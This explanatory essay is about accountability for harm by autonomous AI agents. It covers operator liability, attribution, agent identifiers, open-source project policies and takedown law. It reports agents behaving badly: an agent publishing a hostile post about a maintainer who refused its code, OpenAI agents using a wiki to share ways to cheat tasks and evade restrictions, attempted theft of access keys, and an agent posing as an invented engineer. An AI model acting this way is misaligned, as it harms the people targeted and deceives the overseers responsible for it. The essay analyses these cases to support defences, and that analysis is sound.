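They also argue that this case differs from earlier ones in which people hid behind automated accounts. In those cases the problem was finding the human, while here the agent was the only visible actor and OpenClaw's default settings encouraged its humanlike identity. This difference affects how the incident looked to observers, but there was still a person behind the agent who could explain their choices and face consequences if somebody found them.

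### Making the agent itself answerable

If no human can fairly be blamed, the law could hold the agent itself responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace one such proposal, "electronic personhood", to a European Parliament resolution on robotics. A company is already a legal person that can own money, sign contracts and be sued, although it has no body or feelings. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes the philosopher Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems similarly and assign them a form of moral and legal responsibility.

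Suing an agent is useful only if the agent has money. Suppose an agent with $2,000 in its account causes $50,000 of damage. If its legal personality protected the operator the way a company usually protects its shareholders, the victim would receive $2,000 and the operator would owe nothing. An operator could run many such agents and keep almost no money in each one's account.

The law could prevent this by leaving the operator liable too, but then making the agent a legal person would add little. It might give victims a defendant when the operator is unknown, provided each agent was registered with some assets. But a register could record who the operator was, which would help victims without making the agent a person.

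Punishing the agent is even less promising. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the objection that nobody, human or machine, would be an appropriate subject of punishment. Danaher adds that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were dissatisfied when only banks paid penalties. MJ Rathbun's operator promised to delete its virtual machine, which is about as close as anyone could come to putting the agent to death, but this would do nothing for Shambaugh.

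Compulsory insurance would leave responsibility with people while making sure there was money to pay victims. An insurer could charge more for agents that post without approval, which would give operators a reason to require it. But an anonymous hobbyist can ignore an insurance requirement as easily as any other rule, and victims can't find the policy without first finding the operator.

A compensation fund could pay even when nobody finds the operator. British motor insurers jointly finance a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. If a million operators each paid $1 a year through the price of AI services, a similar fund could pay 200 victims $5,000 each, before costs. Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as ways societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

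Such a fund would be vulnerable to fraud, because a person could run an agent that attacked them and then claim to be its victim. People who ran open-weight models on their own computers might also avoid paying in. Paying the victim would not remove a false accusation or stop an employer's AI system from using it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mainly object that these schemes draw attention away from the people who could have prevented the harm. A company that can easily afford the payments may treat them as a running cost, and an operator has less reason to watch an agent if someone else compensates its victims. The objection is serious when legal personality replaces human liability, but weaker against a fund that pays the victim first and then reclaims the money from any operator or developer at fault. The prospect of having to repay the fund would make operators more careful only if somebody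 had a realistic chance of identifying them.

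## Finding an operator who does not come forward

Somebody would have to identify MJ Rathbun's operator before a compensation fund could reclaim money from that person or a court could order them to pay. Investigators call establishing who runs an agent "attribution", and in February nobody managed to do it for MJ Rathbun.

### What links an agent to a person

An agent leaves records with the companies whose services it uses. Whoever opened the crabby-rathbun account had to give GitHub an email address, and websites commonly log the IP address, or network address, of each computer that signs in. A company that runs a language model on its own servers issues an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill, and usually has a payment card on file. A company that rents out servers has a similar record. An internet provider can often tell which household was using an IP address at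 a particular time.

These records usually identify a person only when combined. For example, GitHub might have an invented name and an IP address, and the IP address might lead to a hosting company that has the operator's payment card details.

| Link | Who holds it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | The website and the email provider | The operator gives a false name and a throwaway address |
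| API key and payment | The model company | An open-weight model on the operator's own computer needs neither |
| Server rental | The hosting company | The agent runs on a computer at home |
| IP address | The websites visited and the internet provider | A privacy service hides the real address, or the logs expire |
| Prompts and memory files | The operator, and sometimes the model company | The operator deletes them |
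| Writing style | Anyone who reads the posts | The model wrote most of the text |
| Hours of activity | Anyone who can see the account | The software works day and night |

Because MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, each of those companies may have a billing record. The company whose model wrote the attack post could in principle search its logs for a sentence from the post and find the account. Model companies often delete these logs after about a month, so the search would have to happen quickly. An outsider would normally need a court order to force the company to search.

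A self-hosted agent running an open-weight model leaves no such record. Investigators would have only the accounts it opened and the addresses it connected from, and a careful operator can disguise both. Their best hope is that the operator makes a mistake, such as signing in once from an undisguised address or reusing an old username.

Public clues are easier to collect but also much easier to misread. A reader of Shambaugh's blog ran an image search on the agent's profile picture and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. The reader thought this might point to a human behind the account. Another replied that it would be more unusual for an OpenClaw agent not to refer to a crab or lobster. The search explained the agent's name but gave no information about its operator.

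### Suing an unknown defendant in the United States

Suppose an agent falsely accuses a maintainer of stealing donations from her project, and nobody admits to running the agent. She saves dated copies of the post, asks the host to preserve the account's records, and sues "John Doe", a placeholder for the unknown operator. A state court is often the safer choice. Federal courts generally hear defamation claims only between citizens of different states, and she can't show where an unknown person lives. Many states give her only a year to sue, and in some courts she must replace "John Doe" with a real name before that deadline.

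The two sides normally exchange evidence after the defendant has appeared, so the person suing needs a judge's permission to start early. Her lawyer can then send the company that hosts the account a subpoena, a legal demand for records. If that company is GitHub, which is based in California, and she sued in another state, she also needs a matching California subpoena. The account holder can anonymously ask a court to block the subpoena.

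The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so many American courts require more than an accusation before they unmask a speaker. An influential test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), in which a software company wanted the names of people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The New Jersey appeals court required a claimant to:

- try to notify the anonymous speaker, including on the same message board, and allow time for a reply
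- identify the exact statements at issue
- show that those statements would support a valid legal claim
- produce evidence for each part of the claim

The judge then balances the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need to reveal the speaker's name. Dendrite failed to get one critic's name because it had not shown that his messages harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councilman wanted to identify someone who had insulted him online. The state's Supreme Court kept the requirements of notice and evidence but dropped the separate balancing step, reasoning that the evidence requirement already protected speakers. A claimant must have enough evidence to get past summary judgment, when a judge can end a case without a trial. The claimant doesn't yet have to prove anything that depends on knowing who the defendant is, such as that the defendant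 knew the statement was false. The councilman lost because the court thought reasonable readers would take the insults as opinion.

The maintainer accused of theft could meet either test if the project's accounts showed that no money was missing. Shambaugh would have a harder time because much of the attack on him was probably opinion. A judge might therefore leave the operator anonymous even if GitHub had a usable record.

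An agent's operator may also have a weaker claim to protection than a human blogger. An operator who says they neither wrote nor read a post can't easily argue that unmasking them would punish their own speech, and claiming the post as their speech would make it harder to deny responsibility for it. No court appears to have ruled on this.

A successful subpoena may produce only an email address and a list of IP addresses, so the claimant needs further subpoenas to the email and internet providers. Under the federal Stored Communications Act, these companies can give a private litigant subscriber records but generally not the contents of a user's messages. She could therefore learn who ran the agent without learning what they had told it. Once the operator is a party to the case, she can demand their files under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure or a state equivalent. The law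 firm Steptoe discusses how that rule relates to notes that AI agents have left for one another.

The cost can easily exceed what she could win, which is a problem for anyone whose losses are small. As an invented example, suppose she needs three successive subpoenas, each costing $4,000 in legal fees and having a 60% chance of leading to the next record. Her chance of reaching a name is about 22%. Because she stops when a lead fails, she would spend $7,840 on average, or about $36,000 for each operator found. Each step can also take weeks or months, while internet providers' logs expire. In California, a claimant from another state may have to pay the speaker's legal fees if the speaker defeats the subpoena and she has not shown a basic case.

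An operator who lives abroad is harder to identify and hold liable. American companies can still hand over their records, but a foreign internet provider may respond only to its own country's courts. A request through those courts can take many months, and the claimant may then have to persuade a foreign judge to enforce an American judgment. Police have stronger powers and channels for working with other countries, but they need a suspected crime, and insulting blog posts are rarely criminal.

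### OpenAI's agents on RubyGems and a German wiki

Companies with lawyers, security teams and complete logs have also stayed silent about their agents. In May 2026, new accounts flooded RubyGems, a public library of packages for the Ruby programming language. The timeline Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published in September starts with one package on 5 May and rises to more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems removed over 500 malicious packages and closed new registrations for four days. Five more packages appeared later in May, and 83 on 18 June.

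At the time, SecurityWeek attributed the flood to "threat actors", and RubyGems' maintainers called it a DDoS attack, an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic. Many of the packages collected information that was already public on British local government websites, so security companies couldn't see the point of collecting it.

In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, were searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had used the wiki as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. According to *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, about half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to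 OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

Anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher", and Azure has many customers, so those clues were weak. Nolan (2026) reports a better one in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. A hoaxer could have copied the names but would have had trouble arranging those visits. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published its story on 4 September.

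A week later, Kitts and colleagues linked the RubyGems packages to the same company. AI-detection software classed the packages they tested as entirely AI-generated. They accept that this is evidence of agents but not of OpenAI. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. The June packages fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages fetched different files of a similar kind. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that these packages used "the same retrieval methods".

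In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds the similarity to the wiki agents' work the most convincing evidence of OpenAI's role. He is probably right, because an impostor in June would have needed to know which files the agents on an obscure wiki were after. But the exact overlap concerns the 83 packages from June. The link to the main flood in May rested on similar methods and on names anyone could have chosen. The researchers state OpenAI's role as a fact in their report's title but write "We believe" in the text. They worked from public packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning, so they couldn't say why the agents had used RubyGems. According to *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, RubyGems said its data could not prove that AI agents had made the packages.

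OpenAI confirmed the same day that the agents were its own. CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" for benign tasks. The company did not call the episode an attack. The researchers say the agents also tried to steal other users' access keys. Dünya reports that RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded.

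OpenAI had apparently never told RubyGems about the episode. The researchers heard this from people in the RubyGems community, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. Willison thinks OpenAI either failed to find the episode in its own logs or found it and decided not to contact the people affected. In the wiki case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

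OpenAI's confirmation came four months after the May flood. Anthropic took more than two months to notice its model's false police tip, and AISI published its report within about a week of its alert.

OpenAI said in its defence that it had treated misalignment mostly as a research question and reported it in research publications. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's contrast with July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company told the public the next day. Treating misalignment as research explains why OpenAI had no routine for reporting such incidents to the public, but it is a poor reason for not emailing the owner of an affected website. The retired developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis said that OpenAI had not contacted him or her, according to a Reuters story on Euronext.

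Nolan reports that US law did not require OpenAI to disclose either episode. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

OpenAI has since become more open about incidents, introducing a reporting process and using it to disclose six more on 16 September, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. By 25 September it had notified "dozens" of third parties, according to Exame's *Fora de controle?* (2026).

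Volunteers have kept searching for other agents by the odd names and repeated phrases they leave behind. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. The volunteers could read the posts but had not traced most of the sites to any company. Public evidence was enough to accuse OpenAI because its agents left thousands of traces, many bearing its name, and the company could then check its own records. An operator with one agent leaves far fewer traces, and there may be no one else with records to check.

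### Agent identifiers, delegation and registration

After the attack on him, Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, had already proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, which people dealing with it could use to look up information such as its history of incidents. Chan and co-authors think identifiers are most useful where a system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or, as MJ Rathbun did every day, contacting people.

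A secure identifier needs more than a name in a profile, which anyone can copy. One design uses a pair of linked digital keys. The operator's software keeps the private key secret. A registry checks the operator's identity and publishes the matching public key beside an agent number. When the agent sends a comment to a website, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the comment, the destination and the time. The website checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the comment. Including the time makes it harder to reuse an old signature.

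The maintainer accused of theft would then have an agent number, and she could ask a court to order the registry to match it to a person. That could replace her chain of three subpoenas with one. The signature would show which key had signed the comment, but not whether the operator had ordered the comment or a thief had signed it with a stolen key.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and co-authors, proposes adding a record of what the operator had permitted. The proposal builds on the systems behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. An agent would carry one digital token identifying its user, another identifying the agent, and a third listing what the user had authorised it to do. The third token might let an agent open pull requests in three named projects until Friday but not publish blog posts. A website could refuse anything outside those limits,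 and investigators could later check whether the operator had allowed a harmful action.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield goes further and argues for a legal registration system for autonomous agents. Drone registration is a precedent. In the United States, owners must register most drones, which broadcast an identifying number in flight. Bystanders can read the number, but only the authorities can match it to the owner. Registering agents would be harder, because a drone is a physical object that somebody has to buy, while a person can copy an agent in seconds.

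Engineers have gone further with identifiers than legislators have. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has a working group on signed requests from automated programs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. A website can use the signature to identify which company's agent is visiting, but the company would still have to say which customer sent it. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on AI agents that includes work on identity, but its standards are voluntary.

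Existing laws mostly concern whether people know they are dealing with a machine. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. A California law from 2019 bans bots from posing as human to influence a sale or a vote. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, so more disclosure of this kind would not have helped Shambaugh find its operator. No American or EU law appears to require a hobbyist to register an agent.

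Anyone planning harassment could leave the identifier out. OpenClaw's code is public, so a user can remove a signing step, and an agent that controls an ordinary web browser can pass for a person. Websites could refuse unsigned agents, but then operators would have more reason to disguise their agents as humans. To stop that, websites would have to ask every visitor to prove they are human. Some researchers propose credentials that prove someone is a real person without revealing which person. An operator could still lend a credential to an agent, though a limit of one credential per person would make it harder to run hundreds of agents.

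Identifiers would work better for finding careless operators. Many would probably keep an identifier that OpenClaw created during installation, just as they keep its default personality file. MJ Rathbun's operator might have switched it off, though, since they had deliberately kept the agent's accounts separate from their personal data.

### GitHub's rule for machine accounts

GitHub's terms of service already make a person answerable for an automated account. Only a human may create an account. A person who sets up a "machine account" for automated tasks must accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is ultimately responsible.

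The rule therefore supports what Shambaugh told the agent in the pull request about its deployer's responsibility. It also gives GitHub grounds to act when an operator denies having written a post. But a valid email address may not reveal who owns it, so GitHub can hold an operator responsible under its terms without knowing their name. The rule also depends on a person accepting the terms, but in the UK government test, the agent ran a second account in the name of an invented engineer.

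GitHub could ask for a phone number, a small payment or an identity document before letting an account post automatically. A payment would create a financial record and make it expensive to run many accounts. It would also shut out some students, and people in countries where international payment cards are hard to get.

### Anonymity and the danger of naming the wrong person

Many people have good reasons to hide their names online, as they may be criticising an employer or a government, or avoiding a stalker. Colleagues know some respected open-source contributors only by username. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because fear of retaliation can silence people with something worth saying.

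Requiring identification only from the operators of agents would be narrower than requiring it from everyone, since an operator could still post anonymously by hand. But the line is hard to draw. A dissident might use an agent to translate and publish reports because doing it in person is dangerous. A broad definition of an agent could also cover someone who writes a post and has software publish it. The case for identification is strongest for agents that contact strangers without a person approving each message, because the operator has sent out something that other people must deal with and that the operator may not be watching.

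A registry of names would also attract thieves and governments. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company. The next year, the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement, finding no clear sign that illegal posts had fallen. A registry that stored names separately from agents' activity, and released a name only on a court's order, would reduce the danger but not remove it.

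Without a reliable official route, people may look for the operator themselves, and their methods produce false matches. If someone compared the operator's statement with the writing of a million programmers, using a test that wrongly matches one person in 10,000, the test would flag about 100 innocent people. Even if it also caught the real operator, each person on the list would have only about a 1% chance of being the right one. People who saw one name from that list, with a few matching phrases beside it, could easily find the match convincing.

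In 2013, Reddit users wrongly linked a missing student to the Boston Marathon bombing, and his family received hostile messages while they were still looking for him. Agents make such mistakes easier to provoke, because a malicious operator could put someone else's username in an agent's personality file or have the agent imitate that person's style. The "oai" labels on the RubyGems packages turned out to be accurate, but someone could have used the same labels to frame OpenAI. A large company can check its logs and reply through the press, but a private person has no comparable way to prove that they were not running an agent.

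Investigators should therefore have much better evidence before naming a private person than before naming a company, and they should take that evidence to a platform or court before publishing it. Some remedies don't require a name. Shambaugh would have needed one to sue for damages, but he obtained the personality file, an explanation and the agent's shutdown while letting MJ Rathbun's operator stay anonymous. A platform that could pass a message to the operator, and suspend the account if nobody replied, could have sought the same things on the first day.

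## What open-source projects and platforms can do

Maintainers and platforms can limit what an agent does without knowing who runs it. Many of their measures are written rules, which work only if the agent obeys them. Others require a named person to answer for each contribution, or set up barriers that work even if the agent ignores the rules. By late 2026, hundreds of open-source projects had rules, and GitHub had begun to offer barriers. Neither would have stopped MJ Rathbun from publishing on its own blog, so people targeted by such posts need a different kind of help.

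### Project policies in 2026

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, and added 36 from well-known projects and organisations such as the Linux kernel. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions. About two-thirds of the policies require a person to be closely involved, for instance by understanding and testing the code. Just under half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable.

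The policies also contain 188 measures against low-quality AI work. The most common are closing pull requests with little or no review (91), banning users (39) and barring autonomous agents (26). The bans on agents appear in at most 9% of the policies, yet Hora and colleagues describe autonomous agents as largely forbidden. That description is fair only if one also counts the policies that require close human involvement, because an agent working alone can't meet that condition.

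Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the rules of 67 prominent projects and communities as of February 2026 and asked what problem each set of rules was meant to solve. Forty accept AI-assisted work as long as a person discloses it, checks it or answers for it. Fourteen rule out at least some AI output, often because nobody can be sure who owns the copyright. The other 13 apply their ordinary quality standards however the contributor produced the code. Yang and colleagues chose visible projects and followed links from one policy to the next, so these numbers don't show how common each approach is across open source.

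Manita and Amari compared six policies more closely. Only two, those of matplotlib and the compiler project LLVM, covered an agent with no human behind it. None of the six limited how much work a contributor could send to reviewers.

One of the other four belongs to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy received a pull request from MJ Rathbun in the same week as matplotlib did. It had adopted its AI policy only weeks earlier, and contributors noticed that the policy assumed a human was operating the tool. They rejected the pull request anyway. On 13 February, Manita proposed a rule on autonomous agents and a checkbox for human verification. SymPy closed the proposed change without merging it on 9 March, and the related issue was still open on 7 May. Manita therefore has a stake in how the study presents this gap, though the dates are on public record.

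SymPy continued to apply the policy after that. In June, Ernest (2026) asked in *AI-assisted SymPy audit* whether the project would welcome reports of bugs that an AI had found and a human had verified. The maintainer Jason Moore replied that SymPy accepts bug reports however people discover the bugs, but expects human communication. His answer covers people who use AI, so the question of agents acting alone is as open as it was in May. Other projects have settled that question in a sentence or two. SciPy's *AI Policy*, which its developers adapted largely from SymPy's, does not permit an agent to write and submit code autonomously.

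But a clear ban doesn't protect the person who enforces it. Matplotlib had one of the strictest policies of the six, and MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh because he applied it.

### Why written rules are the weakest protection

A written rule can stop an agent only if the agent finds it, reads it and treats it as binding. In the Peking University tests, coding agents rarely looked for such rules and mostly carried on when they saw a ban.

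Some projects now give instructions directly to agents. The contribution guide of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tells any unsupervised OpenClaw-style agent to stop and to edit its memory so that it avoids the project in future. DSPy, a Stanford project, tells agents to have their user submit the work instead. The llama.cpp instruction improves on a plain ban because an OpenClaw agent rereads its memory files at the start of each session, so a single edit could keep it away permanently.

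But an instruction in a stranger's file telling an agent to rewrite its own memory looks just like prompt injection, an attack that plants commands in material an agent is likely to read. Developers try to train models to ignore such commands, so a model with good defences against prompt injection might be especially likely to ignore llama.cpp's request.

Yang and colleagues also note that agents and careless people can easily bypass written rules. The rules are still worth writing, mainly for the humans. An operator may read them before choosing projects for an agent, and a maintainer can cite a rule the whole project agreed on when closing a pull request.

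### Requiring a person to answer

LLVM expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their work during review. Vitest, a software testing tool, applies the same idea with less effort. Its maintainers label a pull request "maybe automated" if it appears to come entirely from an agent, and the request closes after three days unless a person responds.

The Vitest rule has the right default, because maintainers don't have to argue with anyone. If nobody is supervising the agent, the request expires. MJ Rathbun's operator, who preferred to let the agent write its own replies, would have had to respond personally or lose the contribution.

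The weakness of demanding a human answer is that an agent can pose as a person, as one did in the UK government test. Without an identity check, the demand mostly stops agents whose operators are inattentive. Those are probably the majority, but other agents are more likely to deceive a maintainer.

### Barriers that don't need the agent's consent

On 13 February, two days after the attack on Shambaugh, GitHub (2026) added two settings that let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people who already have permission to change the code. The timing was probably a coincidence, since maintainers had been asking for such settings for years.

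In June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's cap. Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, organisations have been able to set the cap for all their projects at once, as GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) explains. Projects can also let only collaborators report problems, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026).

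The table compares what the main barriers would do to an agent that behaved like MJ Rathbun.

| Barrier | Effect on the agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Stops the pull request but not comments on existing ones | Shuts out all outside code |
| Cap on open pull requests | None, if the agent opens only one | Slows productive outsiders |
| Issues from collaborators only | Stops it from filing a complaint as a new issue | Loses bug reports from users |
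| Temporary limits on interaction | Can stop comments too, for a while | Silences newcomers for the same period |
| Vouching | Stops an account that nobody knows | Newcomers must first find a sponsor |

The cap is good at controlling volume. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a maintainer of AutoGPT writes that it has made the team want to review pull requests again. OpenClaw received so many that its developers had built bots to fight the spam. GitHub chose these testimonials to promote the feature, so they are weak evidence of how well it works. The cap would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun needed only one pull request and one refusal. It also applies to each project separately, so an agent can still open one request in each of a hundred projects. GitHub says it is exploring controls for this.

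A barrier may also protect individual maintainers, though nobody appears to have tested this. When a setting blocks an agent, no maintainer has to write a refusal, so the exchange doesn't give the agent a named person to research. The agent could still look up who runs the project, but it would have less reason to single out one volunteer.

Vouching is the most far-reaching measure. Vouch, a tool by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, lets a project require newcomers to be endorsed by someone it trusts before they can take part. Projects can also share their lists, so that an endorsement in one counts in another. The Ghostty terminal project publishes a list of people it has denounced for bad AI contributions. People on the list are blocked from contributing, and other projects may consult it. A shared blacklist works poorly against agents because their operators can open new accounts, and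 it could do lasting harm to someone listed by mistake.

Trusted accounts can also be dangerous. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that the new limits reduce the volume of contributions but don't solve the problem of trust. Two of the worst recent attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came through accounts that projects already trusted. In the xz case, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years before the backdoor appeared in 2024. Other accounts, probably fake, had earlier complained that the project's lone maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. An agent could attempt the same thing at little expense and wouldn't give up out of boredom.

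Some projects have changed whether, where or on what terms they accept contributions. The drawing tool project tldraw is automatically closing every outside pull request until GitHub offers better controls. The Zig programming language project moved from GitHub to Codeberg, a smaller site, partly because GitHub kept promoting AI tools that produced work the project forbids. The curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

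### Costs to newcomers and honest users of AI

Agents now open more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*. Many of those agents have a person directing them and checking the result. Suppose a project receives 200 pull requests a month, 80 of them from agents, and only eight of those 80 are unsupervised. A filter that closed every pull request from an agent would stop the eight but also reject 72 that a person had supervised.

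Narrower filters also make mistakes. In *PR descriptions being deleted*, a discussion on SymPy's mailing list, one member suspected that most pull requests without the project's standard form came from people using AI agents. The member suggested banning these requests, but acknowledged that people can legitimately submit code without the web form. An experienced programmer who prefers to submit code from the command line could easily be mistaken for a bot.

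Most of the burden falls on newcomers, because nearly every barrier makes exceptions for people the project already knows. The mypy type-checking project closes a new contributor's pull request if a language model wrote most of it with little human input. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Jake suggested that SciPy bar first-time contributors from using AI to write code, but worried that this would put off valuable people. He accepted that the rule would depend on contributors declaring their AI use honestly. One respondent pointed out that people can make low-effort contributions without AI, and that veterans make them too.

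When GitHub introduced the collaborator-only setting, one commenter called it "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and proposed letting projects block agents specifically. Others replied that maintainers have always been free to refuse contributions. A project owes nobody a review, but most maintainers started as strangers with a small fix, and a project that stops admitting strangers may run short of maintainers later. Hora and colleagues consider it unclear whether blocking users and restricting newcomers is sustainable, and suggest that researchers measure the effect on legitimate contributors.

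For now, it makes sense for projects to match their restrictions to the problems they have. Yang and colleagues recommend tightening controls gradually, starting from what is going wrong. A project with too many submissions needs a cap on them, and one that worries about copyright needs rules on where code came from. Matplotlib and LLVM reserve easy tasks for human learners, which is one of the few restrictions that help newcomers.

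### Preserving evidence and reporting the post

An agent can attack people who don't use GitHub, on any site where it has an account. The first thing to do is save the post, before replying to it or reporting it. The author may alter it, as the agent in the UK test altered its code's history, and a successful report will get it removed.

A useful record includes the full page with its address and the date, the account's profile, and any replies. A copy in a public archive such as the Wayback Machine is harder to dispute than a screenshot, because the target didn't make it alone. If the post is in a public code repository, downloading the whole repository usually captures earlier versions too. Saving whatever led up to the attack, such as the refusal, also helps because it may show why the agent chose this person.

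Since July, project administrators have been able to archive an abusive pull request, which closes it and hides it from everyone except administrators, according to GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026). This removes the abuse from public view but keeps the record. A target who isn't an administrator also loses access, so someone should give them a copy first.

Large platforms ban harassment, threats and the publication of private information. These bans apply to the account, whether a person or an agent is posting, so the target doesn't have to prove that a human meant the post. But platforms often define harassment as repeated behavior. GitHub's policy, for instance, describes habitual badgering or intimidation of a specific person, and a moderator could decide that one hostile essay falls short of that. A report has a better chance if it links every post, comment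 and message together, identifies the sentence that breaks a rule, and mentions any breach of the site's rules on automated accounts. The person reporting should also ask the platform to keep the account's records in case a court requests them later.

### What the Online Safety Act and TAKE IT DOWN Act cover

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites where users post content to assess the risk of illegal material and to take it down swiftly once they know about it. Section 55 covers content that a user posts with an automated tool, and a bot can itself count as a user if the site's provider doesn't control it. The Act therefore covers an agent's comment on a social network, but generally not a post on a website that the agent's operator runs, because the Act regulates what users put on somebody else's service.

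Because many offences require intent, section 192 directs the site to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot, or of the actual controller if the site knows who that is. A moderator can therefore judge an agent's threats without first finding its operator.

This helps only if the content amounts to a crime. Defamation is a civil matter in England, so an ordinary false statement about someone's character is not illegal content under the Act. Repeated attacks may amount to criminal harassment. The Act also made it an offence to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause non-trivial harm, but an operator who never read the post would not have known it was false. Even if the post is criminal, Ofcom, the regulator, supervises the site's systems and doesn't rule on individual complaints.

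For defamatory text, the Defamation Act 2013 may be more useful to someone in England or Wales, because it contains a procedure for posts by people the victim cannot identify. The victim sends the website a notice identifying the words and what is wrong with them. The website has 48 hours to contact the author, who then has five days to respond. To keep the post up, the author must give the website a name and postal address. If the author doesn't respond, the website has to remove the post within 48 hours to keep its legal defence. An anonymous operator would have to either lose the post or reveal themselves to the site. The procedure is much less of a threat to an American host, because American courts won't enforce a foreign libel judgment that conflicts with the host's immunity at home.

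The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is narrower and stricter. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person shown, or someone acting for them, signs the request, identifies the image and states that it was published without consent. Nobody has to know who posted the image, so the removal duty works equally well whether the poster was a person or an agent.

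The Act's criminal penalties are harder to apply to an agent's post because they require a person to have published the image knowingly. The Act also covers only images. If MJ Rathbun had attached a fake nude picture to its essay about Shambaugh, a covered platform would have had two days to remove the picture but could have left the text online.

### Search results

If the post stays up, the target can try to make it harder to find. In the European Union, a person can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in results for their name. The EU's highest court recognised this right in the 2014 *Google Spain* case, and UK law has kept a similar one. In 2022 the EU court ruled that a search engine must remove a result if the person provides enough evidence that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate. The person doesn't need a court ruling first. The target would have a stronger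 case against an invented criminal record than against "He felt threatened", because it is hard to prove that a guess about someone's feelings is wrong.

The United States has no general right of this kind. Google accepts requests to remove intimate images and certain personal details, such as home addresses, and it may act on a court order that finds a page defamatory. Delisting also leaves the page online, where anyone with the link can still read it, as can an AI system that collects web pages itself.

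### Replying in public without facing it alone

Shambaugh's reply worked for him because readers who saw his account first tended to side with him. The Decoder reports that he cited Brandolini's law, the observation that refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making one. The imbalance is worse when an agent makes the claims, because it can write another essay in a minute. He also warned that one person running a hundred agents could target thousands of people.

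A single reply that corrects the main falsehood and links to the evidence gives readers something to weigh against the attack and search engines another page to show. A long argument with the agent is riskier, because agents like MJ Rathbun check for mentions and respond to them, so each answer may prompt another post. But MJ Rathbun apologised after Shambaugh wrote to it, so one calm message may help. If few people have read the attack, it may be better not to reply at all, since a reply could draw attention to it.

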